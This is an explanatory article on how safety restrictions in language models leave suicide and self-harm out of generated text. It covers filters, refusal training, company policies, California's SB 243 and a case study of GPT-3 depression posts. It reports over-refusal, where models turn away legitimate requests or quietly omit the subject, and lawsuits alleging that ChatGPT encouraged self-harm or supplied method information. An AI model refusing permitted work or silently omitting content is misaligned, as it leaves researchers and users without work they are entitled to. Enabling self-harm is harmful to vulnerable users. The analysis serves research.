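# How safety restrictions leave suicide, self-harm and other sensitive subjects out of language-model output

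## How safety restrictions can remove a subject from a model's output

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a large body of human writing. The companies that offer these models restrict what the models will write about, mostly to keep users from harm, and suicide and self-harm are among the most closely guarded subjects. People who describe their depression sometimes mention suicide, but Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* that a set of model-written posts about depression never mentioned it.

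A *coverage gap* occurs when a subject that appears in comparable human text is absent from a model's output, or much rarer there, whatever the cause. Coverage gaps matter to researchers who rely on *synthetic data* (text a model writes to stand in for human text) and to anyone who assumes a model's summary or advice is complete.

### Completion models and chat models

How a model handles a difficult subject depends partly on which of two kinds it is. One kind, the *completion model*, continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of a forum post about self-harm, it writes a similar second half. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) gave six such models the beginnings of 10,376 snippets from web pages to continue. When the beginning was toxic by their definition, the whole passage still counted as toxic 76% of the time.

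A *chat model* is a completion model that its developer has trained further, on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, to treat incoming text as a request and reply to it. The distinction isn't sharp, because a company can train a model to follow instructions and still offer it through an interface that simply continues text. But most of the restrictions below apply to chat models, and a researcher who switches from a completion model to a chat model can run into them unexpectedly. Mori and colleagues also tried ChatGPT but left it out because its content filters would have required them to rework their prompt heavily.

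### Four places where a subject can drop out

If a researcher asks a chat model for fifty first-person posts by people with depression, suicide may be left out at any of four points: training data, model training, prompt design or guardrails. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) name the same four in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of how models handle political figures.

Safety restrictions can first remove a subject when developers choose the training text. Developers gather most of this text from the web, and many remove material that looks harmful. The crudest method is keyword filtering, which Mendu and colleagues point out can flag an article on suicide prevention as toxic because it contains the term "self-harm". They propose separating *topical* text, which discusses a harm, from *toxic* text, which promotes it. This is difficult even for a capable model. They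 had GPT-4 Omni sort web pages that two experts had already labelled, and for toxic self-harm pages its precision was 0.59 and its *recall* (the share of true cases that a classifier finds) was 0.83. The set had only twelve such pages, so the model caught ten and wrongly flagged about seven others.

The amount of text removed depends on which filter a developer picks and how it is set. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus of three trillion tokens (words and word fragments), reports that the same filters for hateful and sexual content removed 5.5–7.3% of web text at one threshold and 29.1–34.9% at another. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several filters on the same web pages in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), and found that one classifier marked only 35.8% of the sentences that another had marked as harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes filtering "without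 over-censoring informative content" as a major challenge. Its pipeline uses the higher of two harm scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible, so a single mistakenly high score can cause a harmless page to be classed as harmful.

The little evidence available suggests that filtering does not make suicide scarce in training text. Mendu and colleagues found that topical pages about self-harm and related subjects made up 0.4% of Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered web archive, but 0.7% of C4 and 1.3% of FineWeb, two corpora that developers had filtered. This is probably because quality filters also remove shopping sites, which leaves news and health pages with a larger share. Outsiders can seldom check particular models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and listed ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose reports do not mention filtering harmful text. If a subject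 does drop out at this stage, the user still receives all fifty posts, about problems such as money worries and bad sleep, with no sign that anything is missing.

The next stage is *refusal training*, in which developers teach the model to decline or redirect certain requests. They are guided by a *content policy*, the provider's written rules on what its models may produce or be used for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it rewards the model in training for appropriate answers, using human preferences and its own material to decide what is appropriate. The researcher may see a refusal in ordinary sentences, perhaps with a helpline number. Because a model picks its words with some randomness, it can refuse a request once and answer the same request on the next try. The model may also comply but avoid the difficult part, in which case the researcher sees no refusal.

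Training of this sort can lead to *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found signs that the internal mechanism models use to reject harmful requests may also lead them to turn away people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Over-refusal is far from universal. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models refused at most 0.075% of benign requests in this area, such as questions about suicide prevention research. That figure counts only refusals, so it would not include answers that left suicide out.

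The researcher's request also reaches the model alongside a *system message*, or system prompt, which Microsoft's *Safety system messages* defines as a set of high-priority instructions that a developer sends to a chat model to steer its replies. Users normally never see it. Microsoft supplies passages for developers to paste in, one of which forbids content that may be harmful "physically or emotionally", which could easily cover a realistic post by a suicidal person. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the page on which the company publishes instructions for its own app, favours "saying less and giving shorter replies" when a conversation feels risky. Such an instruction can lead to a brief, normal-looking answer instead of a refusal, and the user has no fuller version to compare it with.

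Hidden instructions also complicate research because Anthropic applies its published prompts to its app but not to its API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Someone who tries a request in the app and then runs it a thousand times through the API has used two different systems. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows the prompts closely, also noted in September 2026 that crucial portions remained unpublished.

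The last of the four places is the *content filter*, a separate classifier that checks text going into or out of a model and can block it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the completion through a group of these classifiers. According to Microsoft's documentation, the default setting blocks self-harm content of medium severity or higher, and medium severity includes personal experiences of suicide. When text is blocked, the caller gets an HTTP 400 error or a response with "content_filter" listed as the reason it ended. A restriction here leaves a clearer trace than one in the other three places, at least for a developer who checks these codes.

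A classifier can flag a conversation without blocking anything. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses one to detect conversations about suicidal thoughts, including fiction centred on suicide, and to show a banner with crisis resources. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* attributes the banner to "a separate detection system" and says users can dismiss it. The banner therefore doesn't prove that anything was removed from the answer.

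Safety restrictions can also remove subjects other than suicide. Microsoft's default filters apply the same threshold to violence and sexual content, including descriptions of abuse. Mendu and colleagues list sexual-health resources and addiction rehabilitation among the material that a carelessly designed training-data filter could discard.

### Visible loss and silent omission

*Visible loss* is missing output that leaves a trace, such as a refusal or an error message. *Silent omission* is fluent output that leaves out a subject with no sign that anything is missing.

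Visible omissions, such as refusals, are fairly easy to count, and their form gives some hint of their cause. Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three groups: error messages, canned refusals and generated refusals. Error messages appear in the logs. The researchers found canned refusals by counting identical replies to clearly different questions. They classed all other refusals as generated, and detected them by having a second model compare each answer with the Wikipedia page of the person it was about. They attributed the error messages and canned refusals to filters, and the generated refusals to training.

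Inferring the cause of a refusal from its wording can leave a developer stuck. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained on a Microsoft forum of refusals to harmless requests, such as booking a medical appointment, after setting the violence and self-harm filters to block as little as possible. The service returned a stock apology, and its wording alone does not show whether it came from a filter on another category or from the model's own training. One user's complaint is weak evidence of how common such refusals are, but it illustrates the difficulty of identifying their cause.

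Silent omission is harder to detect because it leaves no code to log and no phrase to search for. Reading the output carefully does not help much either, because a single post about depression that does not mention suicide is ordinary, and many real posts do not mention it. The gap is visible only across the whole collection, and only to a reader who knows roughly how often the subject should come up. That knowledge has to come from a *reference corpus*, the human-written text with which the model's text is compared.

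Noels and colleagues had no such standard for what a description of a politician should contain, so they compared the models with one another. If enough models mentioned an accusation of war crimes, for example, they counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. This method misses anything that all the models leave out, which is the concern with suicide, because every large provider has reasons for caution.

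Visible loss can also become silent omission later. Suppose our researcher's program skips every request that returns an error and saves the rest. The finished file contains only fluent posts, and anyone who downloads it cannot tell that the missing ones were disproportionately about suicide.

### Other reasons a subject may be missing

A gap between human and model text is not by itself evidence of a safety restriction. At least four other, more ordinary causes could explain the gap, and they can operate together.

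A subject may be missing from a model's output because the prompt did not ask for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) includes a set of prompts for generating messages by people with depression. One describes depression in terms of sadness, hopelessness and lost interest in activities, and none mentions suicide. A model that writes about sadness in response is following the prompt. Researchers can test this explanation by explicitly requesting the missing subject, but if it then appears, this shows only that the model can write about suicide when told to.

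Alternatively, the model may omit a subject because it favours typical answers. Language models give more weight to likely continuations, and under some settings they always choose the most likely word. If one human post in thirty mentions suicide, a model that always produces the typical post will never mention it, even without a safety rule. But this should also make rare, harmless subjects less common. If toothache and lost pets appear about as often as in human posts while suicide is absent, typicality seems a poor explanation.

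Differences in how the human and model texts were collected can bias the comparison in either direction. In *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*, Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik (2022) analysed 2,607 survey answers about the biggest source of stress in people's lives. Nearly half the participants answered more than once. The survey also included a standard depression questionnaire with an item on thoughts of death or suicide. Depending on the order of the questions, that item may have put the subject in some people's minds, and a model gets no such cue. But 38.8% of the answers came from people with no depressive symptoms, which should make suicide rarer in the human text.

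Finally, the sample may be too small. If a subject appears in a share *p* of human texts, the chance that *n* independent texts all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The vocabulary tables of Aguirre and colleagues keep only words from at least five surveys, and they include "suicidal", so the word appeared in at least five of the 2,607 surveys, or about 0.2%. At that rate, a hundred texts would all lack the word 83% of the time, and a thousand would all lack it about 15% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, a hundred texts would all lack it only about 5% of the time. Model outputs from one prompt also tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them may carry much less information than a thousand human answers.

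A comparison that changes only one layer would identify the cause. Noels and colleagues came close to such a comparison with Google's Gemini, whose developer interface lets callers switch off most of the safety filters. They asked the questions with the filters off and again with the default settings, but used different versions of Gemini, so the differences can't all be attributed to the filters. Isolating the effect of refusal training would require the same model from before that training, which companies rarely release.

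## What company rules and laws say about suicide content

Companies rarely release a model from before its refusal training, but they publish many of the rules that guide that training. Through over-refusal, a model can refuse more than a rule's wording requires, but the wording still shows what the company intended. A company might forbid only instructions for suicide and encouragement to attempt it, or it might forbid the whole subject. Only a ban on the whole subject would rule out a post in which someone describes wanting to die.

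### What OpenAI allows adults

OpenAI's early API policies restricted content that depicted self-harm as well as content that encouraged it. Depiction includes memoirs, scenes in novels and, presumably, synthetic forum posts in the voice of someone who self-harms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are narrower and ban the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm.

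The policies' changelog goes back to February 2021. It lists the addition of content guidelines in November 2021 and the merger of the content and use-case policies in February 2023, but it never mentions self-harm, so it doesn't show when OpenAI dropped depiction from its self-harm rule. Anyone investigating a gap in an older dataset needs the rules from the year it was generated. OpenAI's latest revision, the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists four changes, none of them about adults and suicide.

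The usage policies govern customers, while a longer OpenAI document, the *Model Spec*, describes how the models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and marked this as a rule that developers and users cannot override. If a user asks for ways to die, the model should decline, express concern and suggest a crisis line. It should be just as careful when a user has not mentioned suicide but the context strongly suggests a risk, for example when someone who has just lost their job asks where to buy a possible means of suicide.

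But OpenAI also tells the model not to avoid the subject. In conversations about mental health, it "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI's examples of bad replies to a suicidal user include one in which the model says it is uncomfortable and proposes another topic, and one in which it says it is not a therapist and gives a helpline number. By this standard, a chatbot that steers an adult away from talking about suicide is making a mistake. However, the guidance on supportive conversation is a default that users can change, while the ban on enabling self-harm is fixed, so developers probably have more reason to train a model to hold back in doubtful cases.

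The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave and notes that other systems may block requests separately. Developers who use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service are also subject to Microsoft's default filter, which blocks personal accounts of suicide that OpenAI's current policy doesn't prohibit. Anthropic and Google also forbid customers from using their models to promote or facilitate self-harm.

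### The case for restriction

A series of deaths has put OpenAI under pressure to tighten its rules. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of intensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that the chatbot had coached him (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), and bereaved parents testified to Congress the following month (O'Brien, 2025). In November, Fortune (2025) reported on further lawsuits, in which four of the victims had died by suicide. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey information about a suicide method, and blames OpenAI for deliberately curtailing its safety testing.

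On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people trust it and spend more time with it, and they allege that it has sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. The suits rest on consumer protection law and allege that the company hurt children and deceived adults, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and also replied that no system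 is perfect (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026).

These are allegations, and most of them concern instructions, encouragement or a failure to step in, which a narrow rule would already cover. There is still a good argument for a broader rule. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) describes 2025 research in which a watchdog group found that ChatGPT would write a 13-year-old's suicide letter to their parents. Such a letter contains no instructions and need not encourage anyone, but hardly anybody would want a chatbot to write it for a distressed child.

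A company also can't tell who is asking. A novelist and a person in crisis can type the same request for a suicide note, and the person in crisis can learn to call it fiction. Wrongly refusing the novelist irritates a customer and perhaps weakens a chapter, but wrongly writing the note for the person in crisis could contribute to a death.

Suicide-prevention guidance also supports restriction. Media coverage of suicide can prompt imitation, so specialists have written safe-messaging guidelines for journalists and others who address the public. These advise against describing methods, romanticising a death or presenting suicide as a solution to problems, and they recommend including sources of help. The guidelines still allow discussion of suicide, and they encourage accounts of people who had suicidal thoughts and got through them. Clinicians also learn to ask patients about suicide directly.

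However, the guidelines are poorly suited to synthetic data. A realistic post by someone in despair may well present death as the only way out, and it is unlikely to end with a helpline number. A model that applied safe-messaging rules to the fifty posts in our earlier example would remove some of the features the researcher most needs.

The litigation may also push companies to restrict the subject itself, because a company that expects its chatbot's mentions of suicide to be counted in court has a reason to keep the number low. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits*, court filings in the Raine case show that ChatGPT mentioned suicide more than 1,200 times in the boy's conversations and flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm content, but never ended a session or alerted anyone. The lack of any alert is a serious charge,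 but the number of mentions is harder to interpret because every suggestion to call a suicide helpline also counts as one.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced different rules for adults and minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that ChatGPT should by default not give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. OpenAI would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with under-18s "even in a creative writing setting". This rule bans the subject itself, so it would apply to a 17-year-old writing a short story about a friend's suicide. If a teenager had *suicidal ideation* (thoughts of ending one's own life, with or without a plan), the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

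OpenAI's later descriptions are milder. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published that December, describes safeguards that guide the model to "take extra care" when discussing self-harm and suicide, which assumes that it does discuss them. A separate version for teenagers followed on 18 August 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises "age-appropriate model protections" in areas such as self-harm, while preserving teenagers' ability to "learn, create, and explore". The current usage policies forbid exposing minors to "graphic self-harm" content, a much narrower category than suicide as a subject.

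OpenAI neither repeats nor withdraws Altman's ban on fiction in any of these three documents. Press coverage doesn't settle the matter either. The headline on Ortutay's article describes a chatbot that doesn't talk about suicide, but the article mentions only "content restrictions" around the subject.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a *system card*, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It lists sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods as areas where teenagers face stricter thresholds than adults. Self-harm is not on that list, though the list may not be complete. Separate safeguards limit how much "potentially sensitive content" teenagers see. On a set of difficult self-harm conversations, the two new models scored 0.987 and 0.977 out of 1 for following the rules for teenagers. Tests of this kind mainly check whether a model produced forbidden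 output, so a reply that steered a grieving 15-year-old to another topic would probably pass.

The stricter rules for teenagers can also apply to adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT rather than routinely verifying them. The company says that when it isn't confident of someone's age, it treats them as under 18 and offers adults a way to prove their age. A researcher who generates text in the ChatGPT app could therefore be working under the teenage rules without having chosen them.

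Developers who build their own products for teenagers have less guidance. OpenAI released six ready-made policies for use with a safety classifier in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. None is specifically about suicide or self-harm, so a developer who wants to filter these has to write a definition. OpenAI warns in the announcement that difficulty in writing precise rules can lead to "overly broad filtering".

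### California's SB 243

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required some of this caution. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, regulates *companion chatbots*, systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. An operator may offer one to users only if it has a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". This rule covers users of all ages. For users the operator knows to be minors, the law also requires break reminders at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material.

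The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It exempts some voice assistants, and bots used only for customer service, internal research, technical assistance or similar purposes. It also exempts video-game characters if they talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health or self-harm, which gives game studios a direct incentive to block those subjects. The law does not exempt ChatGPT by name, and whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot may depend on how a court interprets "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A laboratory's program for generating synthetic posts probably falls outside the law, but the model it uses may come from a company that has to comply.

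The clause on content does not distinguish harmful instructions from supportive conversation. The legislature left "suicidal ideation" content undefined, and read literally, the term includes a chatbot gently asking whether someone has thought of ending their life. The clause seems to have a narrower purpose, though, because the only measure it describes is a requirement to show users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service. Operators can do this without removing anything from the conversation. An operator could reasonably argue that a referral, together with a ban on instructions and encouragement, is enough.

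A reporting duty that starts on 1 July 2027 makes the broad reading more plausible. Operators will have to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year about their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Taken literally, this wording would forbid the crisis notice that the same law requires, since the notice is a response about suicidal ideation. The legislature almost certainly did not intend that, but operators will have to work out which responses it meant to prohibit.

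An earlier draft of the bill was clearer than the final law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis described a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation "expressed by a user to the chatbot", and a later analysis for the California Legislature still described it that way. The draft would have required operators to respond to what the user wrote, while the final law requires them to control what the chatbot writes. A protocol for that could have the chatbot say nothing about suicide beyond giving a phone number.

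Summaries by lawyers and policy specialists differ on what content the clause targets. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol* (2025) describes it as "harmful content", although the word "harmful" does not appear in the clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as any "content related to suicidal ideation or self-harm", which would include a supportive conversation.

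Operators have a financial reason to prefer the broad reading. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, but the law gives no similar claim to someone who wanted to talk and got only a phone number.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is closer to California's earlier draft. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts that a user expresses, including by referring the user to a crisis service. It has no equivalent clause on preventing content about suicide, so an operator can comply while its chatbot keeps discussing it.

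### Exceptions for clinicians and researchers

Clinicians and researchers often have legitimate reasons to work with text about suicide, but OpenAI's usage policies give neither group a standing exemption. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to particular partners after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards, and the only example it gives concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Google's policy has allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, which suits research better, but a policy exception does not change how a model has been trained to respond.

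The *Model Spec* has a more practical exception that lets the assistant summarise, translate or classify text the user supplies, even if it would normally refuse to write such text itself. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds little risk. The assistant should therefore be able to summarise a psychiatrist's detailed note about a suicide attempt, or label real forum posts for a researcher.

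The model may not add restricted details that the user did not provide, and OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. This limit covers material such as step-by-step instructions but does not forbid writing an invented person's suicidal thoughts. Still, the rules more clearly permit a study that has the model process human text than one that asks it to write something new.

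Other parts of the usage policies may affect suicide research more than the rule on suicide does. OpenAI bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes", which could cover a tool that searches social media for people at risk. It also bans "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define the term in the policies, so an outside auditor may not know how far they can probe what a model will write about self-harm. The restriction on training other models with OpenAI's outputs is less of an obstacle, because it targets substitutes for the company's own models and services. A small classifier that learns to detect suicidal posts from synthetic examples is unlikely to count as one.

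OpenAI does not discuss synthetic patients or synthetic forum posts in any of these documents. The closest guidance is Altman's statement about fiction for adults. It would permit a story about a suicidal character, and arguably fifty first-person posts by fifty invented people, as long as none contained instructions.

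## Depression posts written by GPT-3 that never mention suicide

None of the 3,120 synthetic posts about depression in the HeadRoom dataset mentions suicide or self-harm. Researchers at the University of Michigan generated the posts with GPT-3, and Mori and colleagues published them in May 2024, before Altman's 2025 statement about fiction.

The researchers reported the omission in three sentences of the paper's limitations section and said it "may be a result of model restrictions". They also warned against using HeadRoom to supplement human data, because it could reinforce biases. Anyone who ignored the warning and trained a screening tool on the posts would give it no examples of suicidal ideation, and might not realise it, because neither the paper's abstract nor the public repository's description mentions the gap.

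### How the researchers made the posts

Mori and colleagues wanted to know whether the troubles GPT-3 attributes to depressed people of different races and genders match the ones those people report. They borrowed the idea from Argyle and colleagues, who found in 2022 that GPT-3 could produce political views that correlated strongly with those of real American voters. Argyle and colleagues coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how accurately a model reproduces the distribution of views or experiences within a group.

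Algorithmic fidelity depends on the distribution of posts, so a model could write one entirely believable post by a depressed Hispanic woman and still have low fidelity. To have high fidelity, it would have to mention suicide, money, family and illness about as often as depressed Hispanic women do over hundreds of posts.

The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The paper describes three contexts (a blog post, a Reddit post and a therapy session), and the repository of Mori and colleagues lists four prompt templates, two of them for therapy:

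- The blog template told the model to act like a depressed person of a given race and gender and describe the main source of stress in their life.
- The Reddit template asked for a post on r/depression, a forum about depression, explaining what was causing the person to be depressed.
- One therapy template had the person answer the question "What is making you feel depressed?"
- The other therapy template asked for the biggest source of stress in their life at the moment.

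The researchers filled in each template with one of four racial groups (Asian, African American, Hispanic or White) and one of two genders, for eight demographic groups in all. Some prompts also specified 2020 or 2021, so that the posts might reflect the pandemic. The rest gave no year, and the researchers treated the results as pre-pandemic. They generated 720 posts from the blog template and 800 from each of the others. In the sample post printed in the paper, the writer feels inadequate, struggles to make ends meet and worries about family.

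For comparison, Mori and colleagues used Aguirre and colleagues' 2,607 survey answers about stress, which came from the University of Maryland project OurDataHelps. The survey also asked participants what they had done to deal with it. Mori and colleagues describe the participants as patients with clinical diagnoses of depression and psychosis, although many had no depressive symptoms when they answered.

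The human and synthetic authors also differ in gender and race. Aguirre and colleagues report that women wrote 71% of the human answers and White participants 68%, while HeadRoom gives each gender and each race an equal share. (The table in the HeadRoom paper swaps the human gender figures.) A fair comparison of how often a subject comes up overall would therefore need to reweight one of the two collections.

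### What the comparison of topics measured

To find out what the posts were about, the researchers used a *topic model*, a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together. It treats each post as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The probability of seeing word *w* in post *d* is

P(*w* | *d*) = Σ θ(*d*, *k*) × β(*k*, *w*), summed over all topics *k*,

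where θ(*d*, *k*) is topic *k*'s share of the post and β(*k*, *w*) is the word's probability within that topic. Suppose a post is 70% about unemployment and 30% about money. If "job" has a probability of 0.05 in the unemployment topic and 0.01 in the money topic, its probability in the post is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.038. The program starts without any topics and adjusts both sets of numbers until they predict the actual words well. People then read each topic's most prominent words and give it a name. Both research groups used a *structural* topic model, in which a topic's share can also depend on facts about the post, such as the author's race.

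Mori and colleagues set the number of topics at 25. Two annotators named them and discarded the unclear ones, which left 23. The annotators' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Aguirre and colleagues had reached only 0.357 on the human answers, so the names are somewhat subjective in both collections. Mori and colleagues then sorted their 23 topics into eleven broader ones, which included work, family, health and immigration status but not suicide.

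They judged that eight topics had a counterpart in the human data, and gave each pair a similarity score. They first converted each topic's keywords into GloVe vectors, lists of 300 numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts. They averaged the vectors within each topic and took the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A cosine of 1 means that the two averages point in the same direction. The scores ran from 0.78 for family to 0.94 for finance, but two sets of random words scored 0.75. Averaging probably raises this baseline by cancelling out much of what distinguishes one word from another. If we rescale the scores so that random words get 0 and identical averages get 1, finance gets 0.76 and family only 0.12.

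The keywords are another reason for doubt, since the ones the paper lists for the family topic in HeadRoom ("can", "stress", "deal", "lot" and "person") have little to do with family. The relationship topic scored 0.92 with "feel", "thing", "make", "depress" and "like", so a high score may partly reflect everyday words that appear in any personal writing.

Even perfect scores would not have shown whether GPT-3's posts left out suicide, because the researchers scored only topics they had already found in both collections. If people had mentioned suicide within a larger topic, such as health, the word would have been at most one of about thirty words averaged into that topic's score.

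Checking the unmatched topics would probably not have revealed the gap either. With only 25 topics, the program tends to find subjects that come up often. If one answer in a hundred mentions suicide, it will probably group those few answers under topics such as health or family. None of the topics Mori and colleagues name for the human texts is about suicide, so the two lists look alike in this respect even if the texts differ.

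A list of topics can be misleading. Mori and colleagues count the pandemic among the topics that appear in HeadRoom but not in the human data, where it didn't form a topic of its own. The participants clearly did write about it, since "covid", "coronavirus" and "pandemic" are among the most distinctive words in the vocabulary tables of Aguirre and colleagues.

The study's other method compared how often groups within HeadRoom used certain categories of words, such as words about money or the body. The researchers compared women with men and each race with the others, then checked whether the human data had the same pattern. This worked well for their question and showed, for instance, that money troubles were more prominent among HeadRoom's men than its women, the opposite of the human result. But a subject missing from all eight groups creates no difference between them, so this method could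 not detect the absence of suicide either.

### How much a count of zero can establish

A direct count doesn't have these problems, but the result depends on what one searches for. The paper does not explain how the researchers looked for mentions of suicide. A search for the words "suicide" and "self-harm" would miss a post that only expresses a hope of not waking up tomorrow. The posts are public, so someone could check them for indirect expressions too.

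Suppose the count of zero is right. The model might still mention suicide occasionally, and simply not have done so in this sample. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a count of zero, take the earlier formula for the chance that *n* independent texts all lack a subject, (1 − *p*)^*n*, set it to 5% and solve for the rate *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

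If none of 3,120 posts mentioned suicide, we could say with 95% confidence that the model mentions it in at most 0.096% of posts, or fewer than one in a thousand.

That calculation assumes the posts are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. If the researchers used every combination of four templates, eight groups and three options for the year (none, 2020 or 2021), they had 96 prompts, each of which produced about 32 posts on average. If all the posts from one prompt were near copies, HeadRoom would effectively contain only 96 independent posts, and the upper limit would rise to 3.1%.

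The truth is probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for samples that come in clusters:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of posts per prompt, and ρ measures how much posts from the same prompt resemble each other in whether they mention the subject. When ρ is 0, they are no more alike than any other posts, and when ρ is 1, either all of them mention it or none does. The table applies the formula to HeadRoom. Its last column gives the chance of finding no mentions if the model's true rate were 0.19%, the lowest possible rate for the word "suicidal" in the human answers (five out of 2,607).

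| ρ | Effective number of posts | Upper limit on the model's rate | Chance of no mentions at a true rate of 0.19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,120 | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 752 | 0.40% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 186 | 1.6% | 70% |
| 1 | 96 | 3.1% | 83% |

If the posts are independent, the model almost certainly mentions suicide less often than the participants used that one word. But a correlation between posts (ρ) of only 0.1 would make a count of zero unremarkable even if the model mentioned suicide at the participants' rate. Mori and colleagues do not estimate ρ. Even 96 may overstate the number of independent samples, because many of the prompts differ by a single word and could easily lead to similar posts.

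How often people mention suicide when they write about depression is just as uncertain. Mori and colleagues cite Aguirre and colleagues to say that real depression texts "tend" to mention suicide and self-harm, but the cited paper gives no rate for either. Its only evidence is that "suicidal" appears in one table, among the thirty words that most distinguish Hispanic or Latinx participants' answers from Asian American participants' answers. No word in the vocabulary tables refers to self-harm.

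This kind of table shows which words one group uses more than another, so a word that every group used often would not stand out. The true rate for "suicidal" could be far above 0.19%. But many participants answered several times, so the minimum of five surveys might come from only one or two people. Some participants could also have been writing about a relative.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the missing figure, the share of human answers that mention suicide. If it were 3%, finding no mentions in HeadRoom would be surprising even with an effective sample of 96. If it were 0.19%, finding none might easily be luck. Some gap still seems likely, but only because people who write about their depression sometimes mention wanting to die.

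### Whether a restriction was the cause

The best support for the researchers' suggestion is that they left ChatGPT out because of its content filters, so OpenAI evidently restricted this kind of writing in one of its products. But text-davinci-003 accepted the prompts without the heavy rewording that ChatGPT would have needed, so a filter triggered by any depressed character probably doesn't explain why the HeadRoom posts never mention suicide.

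If a restriction did play a part, it more plausibly did so through training. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company has retired or plans to retire, groups text-davinci-003 with the "InstructGPT" models rather than the base models. The training of InstructGPT models included people's ratings of answers. OpenAI's early API policies restricted depictions of self-harm, so raters might have preferred answers that avoided the subject. This is speculation, though, because HeadRoom's posts don't show what the model learned from its raters.

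Blocked requests could also explain why the posts never mention suicide. Each template has exactly the planned number of posts, so either no request failed or the researchers reran the ones that did. Rerunning them could have replaced a few refused posts about suicide with acceptable posts about work, and the finished dataset would not show it. The paper reports no failed requests.

The wording of the prompts is a simpler explanation. Two of the four templates asked about stress and produced 1,520 posts. The other two asked what was causing the depression and produced 1,600. Suicidal thoughts are more often a result of depression than a cause of it, so someone asked why they are depressed will more naturally talk about a divorce or a lost job. A model could therefore answer these prompts properly without mentioning suicide.

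The question put to people also asked what they had done to cope, which none of HeadRoom's templates did. Someone describing therapy or a stay in hospital has an obvious reason to mention suicidal thoughts. Mori and colleagues add that their posts are relatively short, which leaves a writer less room to get from the immediate problem to its worst consequences.

Still, the prompts may not fully explain why the posts never mention suicide. The survey also asked about stress, and "suicidal" appeared there at least five times. The Reddit template placed its character on a forum for people with depression, where real users presumably write about more than causes.

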